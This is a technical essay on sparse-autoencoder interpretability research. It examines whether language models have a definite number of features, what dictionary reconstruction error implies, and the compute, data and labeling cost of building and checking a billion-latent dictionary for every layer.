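Several later projects have used dictionaries on large models, but mostly for purposes that didn't require a record number of latents.

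In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million latents to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. That is close to the 34 million in the largest Sonnet dictionary, but the Haiku latents are spread over all the model's layers instead of describing one. They also come from a different kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons and not just to reconstruct a single set of activations. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

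OpenAI's dictionary for the base model of GPT-4o had only 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. That was enough for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which looked for latents connected with one type of misbehavior and did not require a full inventory.

Activations for training dictionaries on very large models have become easier to collect. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording 3 billion activation vectors overnight from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on them and used the latents to steer the model's reasoning, but it doesn't give the number of latents. Training smaller dictionaries also takes little hardware now. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire, describes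 fitting one with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU. That is the size of Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Sonnet, although the post used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Companies may have trained larger dictionaries without publishing them, but a larger feature count would reveal little about the model unless it came with something like the frequency test.

### What the unexplained activations imply

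The Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A share of variance can't be converted into an equal share of features, so we can't conclude from this that about a third of Sonnet's features were missing.

A feature's contribution to the variance depends on how often it is active. Suppose a feature is active once per billion tokens and accounts for 10% of the squared length of the activation vector when it is active. Averaged over all tokens, it contributes about one part in 10 billion. A million features like this would contribute 0.01% of the total, and a billion would contribute 10%. So a dictionary could explain 99.99% of the variance and still be missing a million rare features. This direction of the argument matters more for safety, because leaving out a feature that is active only in unusual circumstances will barely affect the reconstruction error.

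Large errors can also occur when no features are missing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that its penalty on activity makes latents systematically too weak. For a latent whose direction is at right angles to the others that are active, and whose correct strength is $a$, training minimizes

$$(a-f)^2 + 5f,$$

where $f$ is the strength the autoencoder assigns and 5 is the penalty used for Sonnet. The minimum is at $f = a - 2.5$, so every such latent comes out 2.5 too low. The researchers had scaled the activations so that their average squared length equaled the width of the layer. If 200 latents are active and the width is 8,192 (Anthropic hasn't published the real one), the shrinkage alone produces an error of about 15% of the squared length. This is a rough illustration, since real latents overlap, but it suggests that a substantial part of the missing variance could come from the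 penalty.

OpenAI's method has no such penalty, but its error didn't seem to be heading toward zero either. Gao and colleagues found that a curve with a constant floor fitted error against dictionary size much better than one that falls to zero. In their formula for error based on the total number of latents and the number active, the floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 latents active and about 16% with 512. These figures are extrapolations from much smaller dictionaries, and a separate fit of error against training compute has a floor of 9%. They hadn't expected any floor, and suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case.

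*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigated what the error consists of. The researchers used hundreds of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each autoencoder, they subtracted the reconstruction from the original activation vector to get the error vector, then tried to predict the error vector by multiplying the original vector by a fixed matrix.

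This predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Missing features would make the error predictable in this way. If a dictionary has no latent for French, its error on French text will contain the French direction, and a weighted sum of the activations can detect when the text is French. So the predictable part of the error may well contain features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

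The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was held fixed. Engels and colleagues inferred that the missing features are mostly in the predictable part, since only that part shrinks when a dictionary learns more. They also trained new autoencoders on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than the others reconstructed the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret, which supported the inference.

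They then divided the error into three portions: unpredictable error, predictable error that would remain however large the dictionary became, according to their fitted curve, and error that shrinks as latents are added. They attributed only the third portion to absent features. If this is right, a much larger dictionary would mainly reduce that portion. The division assumes that the trends continue to sizes nobody has tested, and it comes from models far smaller than Sonnet or GPT-4, so it would be unwise to apply the proportions to those models.

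The error that larger dictionaries don't remove may not be harmless noise. Engels and colleagues found that both the predictable and unpredictable parts of this error worsened a model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Some of it may be structure that is active too often for a sparse method to handle well. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth of tokens have functions in the model and aren't just a by-product of training.

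Some of the error at one layer may be information that appears more clearly at another. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a clause separates them. Removing the error terms from the relevant circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it completely. The researchers suggest that the errors may hold intermediate steps of features that the model builds over several layers. Engels and colleagues also reduced the unpredictable error more by using latents from earlier layers than by improving how the autoencoder chose its own. A concept missing from a list for one layer could therefore still be in a list for the whole model.

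A dictionary with no reconstruction error could still be a poor list of a model's features. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible vector would reconstruct everything perfectly. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* makes a related point about the kind of network used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model computes something in two steps, a transcoder can reproduce the final result exactly while skipping the intermediate features, and the sparsity penalty favors this because fewer latents are active.

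## Whether a model has a definite number of features

Increasingly large dictionaries have not so far converged on one set of latents. If they had, the size of that set would be good evidence of how many features the model has. Either dictionaries are a poor way to find a definite set of features, or the model has no such set.

### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer model. In the dictionary with 512 latents, only one responded specifically to base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three that did, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

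Of the three base64 latents, one activates mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings it activates on and found ordinary text. The split between letters and digits reflects something the model has learned about its tokenizer, which merges neighboring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit token. The digit latent therefore gives digits a much lower score as the next token.

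Splitting can produce many latents for a single word. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a narrower one for machine learning text does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Some latents also merge as others split, so researchers can't count features by following each latent until it stops splitting.

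Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with a few less specific latents. On this view, a model has a definite number of features, but finding that number matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary would still be a fair summary of the full set.

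A dictionary can also keep splitting features when the data contains no finer ones. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on synthetic data with two true features, each producing a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. Splitting alone is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the finer distinction. Evidence about the model's predictions, such as the lower score for digits, is much stronger.

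Another effect, absorption, changes what a latent means without changing the number of latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leave the S latent off. The reconstruction is equally good, and in a simple case from Shi and colleagues, the total latent strength falls from 2 to 1. They also report an example from Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short". A list of this dictionary's latents would include "starts with S", even though that latent misses some words that start with S.

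### Testing whether dictionaries find basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the hope behind the conjecture. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A model with a canonical set would have a definite number of features. Their main tests used eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, for one layer of GPT-2 small.

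To test completeness, researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. The reconstruction error falls if a latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the latent duplicates information already there, the error rises because the dictionary now adds the same thing twice. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by direction, counting a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

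In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smallest dictionary's, so roughly half of the improvement came from new information and the rest from finer versions of existing latents.

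This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It is compatible with the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary might still be complete.

The test of atomicity is more of a problem for the conjecture. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 latent directions of one large dictionary and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild them from only 2,304 directions, which they call meta-latents. Using an average of four meta-latents per latent, the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% of a random vector in the layer's 768 dimensions, so the large dictionary's latents clearly share a lot of structure.

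Many of the meta-latents are interpretable. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

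Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries often combine features to reduce the sparsity penalty, as in Smith's example, where a dictionary uses nine latents for colored shapes that the model represents with six directions. If so, a larger dictionary contains both new features and new combinations of old ones, and we can't tell from its size how many of each it has.

Of the requirements for being canonical, dictionaries came closest to meeting uniqueness. When the researchers trained two dictionaries of the same size from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the latents that did not reappear carried little of the useful signal and tended to lie in a small subspace that did reappear from run to run. Repeated training at a fixed size therefore gives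 fairly consistent results, and most of the ambiguity comes from the choice of size.

Shi and colleagues point out that the tests' cutoff of 0.7 divides a continuous range of similarities, and that the second autoencoder analyzed only the directions of latents, not what the model does with them. GPT-2 might use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though it resembles a sum of other directions. The 45% of the variance that the meta-latents didn't explain could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Their results are good evidence that making dictionaries larger won't reveal a definite number of features, but a model might still have a definite number that this method can't find.

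### Whether the days of the week are one feature or seven

Counting features is also difficult because a feature may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle, which lies in a two-dimensional plane within the activation space. The researchers found the circle by grouping latents with similar directions and examining the part of the activations that each group reconstructs.

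Engels and colleagues also proposed a rule for counting features that have several dimensions. Such a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two independent features. If each breed of dog had its own direction, the breeds would be separate features, because only one is active at a time. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible and counts as one. Real activations are noisy, so in practice they measure how close a feature comes to being reducible.

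The circle of days can't be split in either way. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. They also aren't active at separate times, because both are usually nonzero. By this rule, the days of the week are one feature with two dimensions. If the model had given each day its own direction at right angles to the others, they would be seven features by the same rule.

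A circle makes it easy to calculate with days. Neighboring days are about 51° apart, so turning about 257° from Thursday gives the day five days later, Tuesday. To test whether models use the circle this way, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered such questions. They present the results as evidence that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

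Shi and colleagues describe the evidence more cautiously. Changing only the activations in the circle's plane reproduced most of the effect of changing the whole layer. This shows that the plane carries most of the relevant information, but not that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has equally clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and guessing would get about 7 right.

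The circle may also have another explanation. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Prieto and colleagues in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a circle much like the one for months. We therefore can't tell from a circle alone whether the model has one two-dimensional feature or many one-dimensional features in superposition.

A later layer could also read the seven days as separate features. A weighted sum pointing toward Monday gives 1 on Monday, about 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values on the other days. Subtracting 0.62 and applying a ReLU leaves a signal that is positive only on Monday. So the plane contains one feature by the rule of Engels and colleagues, two if we count dimensions, and seven if we count the values that a simple neuron could pick out.

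### How a curved feature can absorb latents

A dictionary can give another answer to how many features there are. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The circle is an example of a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along a single direction.

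Four latents at right angles are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle. But reconstructing a point halfway between two of them takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing at it would need a strength of only 1. Adding latents therefore reduces the sparsity penalty, even though the circle hasn't changed. In the experiment, the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling.

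Their concern is that latents used for tiling aren't available for rarer features. They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains with that many latents. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent each is enough, and a dictionary finds the $N$ most common features.

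The result can be very different if every feature is curved. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^{1+\alpha}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $1/n^\beta$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. Even a single curved feature can greatly reduce the number a dictionary finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$. A dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because it used the other 97 million latents on the curved one.

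They don't know whether this happens in real models, and their strongest evidence suggests it may not. When they let the strength of the synthetic features vary, as it does in real activations, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This is likely because each latent responds to a single weighted sum. A point of strength 1 in the latent's direction and a point of strength 2 at 60° to it both give a reading of 1, so the latent can't respond only to a narrow part of the circle.

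Dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B also contain few near-duplicate latents, whereas extensive tiling should produce many. In the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, the nearest neighbor of each near-duplicate was a dead latent.

The evidence on $\alpha$ is less clear than they suggest. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, as activation frequency falls from the most common Gemma latents to the rarest. But their formula implies a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. The frequency rule found for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which concepts become rarer roughly as $1/n$, would put $\alpha$ near zero, which is also harmless. Neither estimate is firm, because both assume that latents match features one to one.

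However, Shi and colleagues report experiments by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) on Llama 3.1 8B, in which five types of autoencoder spread curved features over many more latents than the features have dimensions. Nobody has shown losses in real dictionaries as large as those in the simulation. Even without tiling, a circle takes about four latents, so counting latents would overstate the number of such features about fourfold.

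### Whether there is a list to find

All of these problems could come from the method of measurement. Smith's objection to the strong feature hypothesis goes further, because he doubts that a model must have a definite list of features.

Smith also argues that there is no natural place to stop dividing concepts. "Dog" could be a single concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate feature or a variation on "dog". A catalog of features can always be made more precise. Smith compares making such a catalog to what a Borges character does when he gives every number its own name, which misses the point of a number system.

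Smith also argues that a direction may have no meaning outside the computation that uses it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. In small language models, he found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest activations on general text suggested a more specific meaning. The right label for such a latent depends on which computation one is studying.

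Smith's most important point about feature counts is that a model may know something without representing it anywhere as a separate item. A chess program such as AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations led to better positions. The program represents its choice but may not represent the reason anywhere. Smith calls this kind of knowledge "tacit", a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If language models have much tacit knowledge, a model may be able to name a London borough without having a feature for it that a larger dictionary could find.

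Smith establishes that a language model's knowledge can be tacit, but he doesn't measure how much of it is. He would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a model. Some evidence also suggests that features are more than a convenient description. Bricken and colleagues found many similar features in separately trained models, as we would expect if the models represented a common set.

Researchers can accept most of Smith's case and still count features if they give up the idea of a natural list and state what the count is relative to. Shi and colleagues define such a measure, the packing degree. The researcher chooses a list of candidate features, a layer, a dataset, an error tolerance and a type of decoder. The packing degree is the size of the largest set of overlapping features from the list that one decoder can read within the tolerance, divided by the layer's width.

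For two rare features stored as opposites in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder. With a linear decoder, it is 0 unless the tolerance allows half the variance to go unexplained. Both answers are correct because they apply to different decoders. Whether "dog" and "greyhound" are separate features becomes an open choice about what to put on the list.

A count with stated conditions is a good answer to the charge that counting features is meaningless. It could show whether one layer packs features more tightly than another, or whether a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. But it doesn't help show whether an interpretation is complete, because it can't include features that nobody listed, and it leaves out all tacit knowledge. Shi and colleagues also found no reported measurement of packing degree for any of the trained networks they surveyed.

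### Four counts for one layer

In a September 2026 review of the field's open problems, Shi and colleagues listed "How many features does a model have?" as a question that needed reformulating. They distinguished the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read together, and the number a network can compute. They separated all three from the width of a dictionary, which is a training choice.

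The layer of GPT-2 small that Leask and colleagues studied shows how far apart these numbers can be. It has 768 dimensions.

- **Representable features.** If no two directions may overlap by more than 0.3, the formula for random directions guarantees room for $\exp(768 \times 0.3^2/4)$, or about 32 million.
- **Jointly readable features.** The dictionaries for this layer typically had about 42 latents active per token. If 42 features are active at once, Vompa's guarantee for random directions (a 99% chance that every reading is within 0.5 of the truth) doesn't cover even 768 features. The number that is certain to be readable is then 768, using orthogonal directions.
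- **Computable features.** For layers of $n$ neurons, the limit is of order $n^2/\log n$. Treating the layer as 768 neurons and setting the unknown constant to 1 gives about 62,000.
- **Dictionary width.** The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained had 98,304 latents.

Each number also changes a great deal with a single assumption or choice.

| Count | Assumption or choice | Number | Alternative | Number |
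|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representable | overlap up to 0.3 | 32 million | overlap up to 0.2 | 2,200 |
| Jointly readable | 42 active at once | 768 | 5 active at once | 1.1 million |
| Computable | constant of 1 | 62,000 | constant of 10 | 620,000 |
| Dictionary width | largest trained | 98,304 | smallest trained | 768 |

The alternatives even reverse the order, giving far more readable features than representable ones. The two results are consistent because the guarantee for readable features allows some pairs of directions to overlap by more than 0.2. Sound calculations could therefore support describing this layer as having either 768 features or 32 million.

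None of these is the number of features GPT-2 uses at this layer. For safety, the most relevant count would be the number of features that affect the model's behavior, but Shi and colleagues list how to define that count as an open problem. A definition would have to specify what makes two features distinct, which interventions to test, how large an effect must be, and which other behaviors must stay the same. Without a rule for distinctness, the count would have no limit, because listing the same direction again, or at twice the length, would add another entry that passes the test.

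A count based on behavior could also include features that the count of readable features misses. A later layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a feature could change what the model does even if its value can't be read within the chosen tolerance.

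## What it would cost to find and examine every feature

Nobody knows how many latents a complete dictionary would need, but we can work out what a dictionary of a given size would cost. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include concepts that occur once per billion tokens, so we assume a billion latents for each layer. The true number of features could be far higher or lower, but most of the costs are easy to rescale.

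### Training the dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder with $F$ latents, for a layer of width $d$, has about $2dF$ weights, because each latent has one direction for reading the activations and one for writing them back. Training a network usually takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to run the network and four to work out how to change it. Training on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

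$$12\,d\,F\,T$$

operations.

The formula's estimates are close to the compute used in a real project. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One dictionary with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight chips running at about half their theoretical speed. Given the published speed of those chips, that is about 2.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The formula gives 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, assuming that the dictionary was for the residual stream of the 9B model. The whole suite has more than 30 million latents and used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, or more than 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The formula gives a total of 5 to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> for all the suite's dictionaries.

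For a large model, assume a width of 8,192, 100 layers, a billion latents per layer and 10 billion training tokens. Each layer then takes

$$12 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^9 \times 10^{10} \approx 10^{24}$$

operations, and all 100 layers take about 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the dictionaries would cost about five times as much.

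It is arguably fairer to compare the dictionaries with the model they describe. A standard model has about $12d^2$ weights per layer, so training it on $D$ tokens takes about $72d^2D$ operations per layer. Dividing the cost of the dictionaries by the cost of the model gives

$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{F}{d}\cdot\frac{T}{D}.$$

The ratio of the dictionaries' training compute to the model's depends on the number of latents per dimension and the fraction of the model's training data that the dictionaries need, but not on the number of layers. A billion latents is about 122,000 per dimension. Assuming the model was trained on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the dictionaries use a thousandth of that data and take about 20 times as much compute to train as the model. For comparison, Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, but most of Gemma Scope's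 dictionaries had 131,072 latents or fewer.

This helps explain Anthropic's judgment that covering every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this untenable and says the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms. Anthropic didn't publish a calculation, but the formula leads to the same conclusion for any dictionary of roughly the assumed size.

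More compute also seems to buy less and less. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries with the curve

$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the part of the error that compute can remove takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. If the curve held all the way to a budget equal to GPT-4's entire pretraining, the error would still be about 15%, so spending more on the same method looks like an expensive way to capture what remains.

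### Finding enough examples of rare concepts

Ten billion tokens are too few to learn the rare concepts that would justify such a large dictionary. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear only about ten times. Suppose an autoencoder needs a thousand examples to learn a latent. It would then need 10<sup>12</sup> tokens, and training would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations per layer, or 10<sup>28</sup> for all 100 layers. That is 500 times the estimate for training GPT-4. If a hundred examples were enough, the total would still be 50 times that estimate.

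A measured trend gives a similar estimate of the data needed. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs before it stops improving grows roughly as $F^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. If 40 billion tokens were about enough for their 16 million latents, a billion latents would need around 600 billion. On this trend, ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much compute to train. They note that the trend must break eventually, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise fall toward zero. Beyond that point, very large dictionaries would need more data than the trend predicts.

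The activations would not all have to be stored, because the model could be run again to regenerate them. At two bytes per number, 10<sup>12</sup> activation vectors of width 8,192 take up about 16 petabytes per layer, or 1.6 exabytes for 100 layers. That is about 15 times the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind (2025) stored for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope. Running a model of this shape on 10<sup>12</sup> tokens takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and produces the activations for every layer at once. Lieberum and colleagues found it at least ten times cheaper to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to generate them a second time. That saving matters a lot when the dictionaries are small, but with a billion latents per layer, even generating the activations several times would be a negligible part of the total cost.

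Shuffling isn't a serious limit either. Activations from the same passage resemble each other, so researchers shuffle them before training. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that shuffling became a major problem at 100 terabytes, because every job had to read the whole dataset. The team switched to shuffling in several passes, each of which makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. Four passes can handle 100 petabytes, and by the same arithmetic five would cover the 1.6 exabytes.

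The size of the dictionaries is a bigger problem. Each layer's dictionary would have about 16 trillion weights, and the full set would have about 1.6 quadrillion. By comparison, all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 together have a little over one trillion weights.

### Labeling and checking a billion latents

Each latent in a trained dictionary still needs a label, which a person or a language model writes after reading passages that activate it. Anthropic's researchers found that even their 2024 dictionaries had too many latents to inspect them all, so they used prompts about particular topics to find interesting ones.

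Before anyone can examine a latent, someone has to collect passages that activate it. Anthropic drew its examples from a sample of 100 million tokens, storing the strongest activations of each latent and a random selection of others. A latent that activates once per billion tokens has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. Assuming researchers need 20 examples of such a latent, they would have to search about 20 billion tokens. Running the autoencoders alone on that much text would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for 100 layers, more than the estimate for training GPT-4. Researchers could avoid most of this computation by saving examples while training the autoencoders.

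Suppose a language model uses 5,000 tokens to write each label and 20,000 to test it, at \$1 per million tokens. Labeling would then cost 2.5 cents per latent, \$25 million per layer, and \$2.5 billion for 100 layers. A better model at ten times the price would raise the total to \$25 billion. If a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> operations, training the plain autoencoders on 10<sup>12</sup> tokens would cost about \$10 billion. Labeling is therefore a substantial part of the cost, and would be most of it if training became much cheaper.

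It is less clear whether the labels would be good enough. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the latent is active, so it can get a high score from an automatic grader. But the label also fits all the other uses of "stop", where the latent is inactive. To catch this error, a grader has to check whether the latent is active on text that fits the label. Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive when GPT-4 had to predict the activations. They also expect the error to become more serious in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

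*Scaling Monosemanticity* has a similar gap. Claude 3 Opus rated how well passages that activated a latent matched its label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The label "the word stop" would get a 3 on every passage containing "don't stop". The researchers also chose the latents in that test for their straightforward meanings, so the scores are weak evidence about a typical latent.

A much stricter test is to run the model with each latent's real strength replaced by the strength that its explanation predicts. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using a method that takes little compute and explains each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. In the best case, the model still predicted text better than a simple table of which word tends to follow which, but the substitution lost most of what the original autoencoder had captured. Explanations in ordinary English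 could express much more than token patterns, so this result is closer to a minimum for label quality than a fair estimate of what current models can do.

Even low error rates produce many errors at this scale. Assuming 1% of labels are seriously wrong, each layer has 10 million bad labels. Also assuming an automatic check flags one in a thousand harmless latents as possibly dangerous, each layer produces a million false alarms. A person spending ten minutes on each false alarm would need about 80 working years for one layer and about 8,000 for the whole model.

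### From latents to circuits

The safety claims that motivated a complete list of features are mostly about how features interact. If two layers have a billion latents each, there are 10<sup>18</sup> pairs of latents between them that might be connected. Across all pairs of layers in a 100-layer model, there are about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

Calculating the connections is feasible. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders for single layers. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so a single number describes it. Each number takes about $2d$ operations to calculate, so all of them would take roughly 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or four times the estimate for training GPT-4. Storing the results at two bytes each would take around 90,000 times as much space as the data for Gemma Scope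 2, so researchers could keep only the largest.

The largest connections may not be the most important. Anthropic's researchers worried in 2024 about interference in the weights, meaning connections that exist only because features share directions. Some large connections also join latents that are never active together. Attention patterns vary in a working model, so a list of direct connections leaves out part of how the model moves information between tokens.

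The usual alternative is to study one prompt at a time, since only a few hundred latents are active on each token. This takes far less work than examining every feature, but finding the relevant latents still takes some. In one example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the prompt asks Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents with the largest effect on its answer, "Sacramento", represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most strongly active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Of the ten most active latents, only three were among the ten that had the largest effect when removed. Ranking latents by a gradient-based estimate of their effect picked out eight of those ten.

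The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it does show that tracing a known behavior doesn't require examining every pair of latents. A claim that no dangerous circuit exists anywhere, however, covers prompts nobody has tried, and the number of possible prompts has no useful upper limit.

### How much cheaper it could get

The plain autoencoder wastes computation because it does arithmetic for every latent on every token, even though almost all of them are inactive. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the inactive latents when reconstructing the activations. If training updates skip them too, the only large computation left is reading the activations to decide which latents are active. That takes about $2dF$ operations per token instead of $12dF$, a sixfold reduction.

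*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies this reading step as the remaining bottleneck, since most earlier work sped up the writing step. One way to reduce this work is a mixture of experts, which both Anthropic and OpenAI suggested in 2024. A small network sends each token to one of many smaller dictionaries (the experts), so the others don't run. The chosen dictionary still has to check all of its own latents, but assuming 1,000 experts, that is a million latents instead of a billion.

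The table applies these savings to the same model, with an assumed width of 8,192 and 100 layers. Each row is based on a billion latents per layer, except the last, which is based on a billion shared by the whole model.

| Design | Training tokens (assumed) | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoders | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 |
| Plain autoencoders | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> | 500 |
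| Skipping inactive latents | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 80 |
| Skipping inactive latents, 1,000 experts | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.08 |
| Skipping inactive latents, one dictionary for all layers | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.8 |

In theory, a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed for training from an impractical amount to a modest one. The saving depends on the experts learning different things. A token usually has many active features at once, such as French, legal writing and a particular city, and a single expert has to represent all of them. Every expert that sees French text would need its own copy of a common feature like French. If most latents were copies, a dictionary with a billion latents would contain far fewer than a billion distinct directions, and researchers would have to label each copy.

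Storing fewer weights may also reduce a dictionary's quality. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries that need far fewer weights because each latent writes to only a small, fixed number of the layer's dimensions. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 1B, these dictionaries recovered less of the model's performance than ordinary ones, but most of the gap came from the encoder's single pass over the activations. A slower method that picks out latents one at a time largely closed the gap without changing the dictionary, though its extra computation offsets some of the savings each time someone uses the dictionary.

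Sharing one dictionary across layers could lower the cost because features often persist from one layer to the next. McDougall and colleagues saw signs of this when they joined single-layer dictionaries into multi-layer ones. Many latents represented more or less the same concept, so the researchers had to develop a method to leave out the duplicates. If a billion latents were enough for the whole model rather than for each layer, training and labeling would each cost a hundredth as much.

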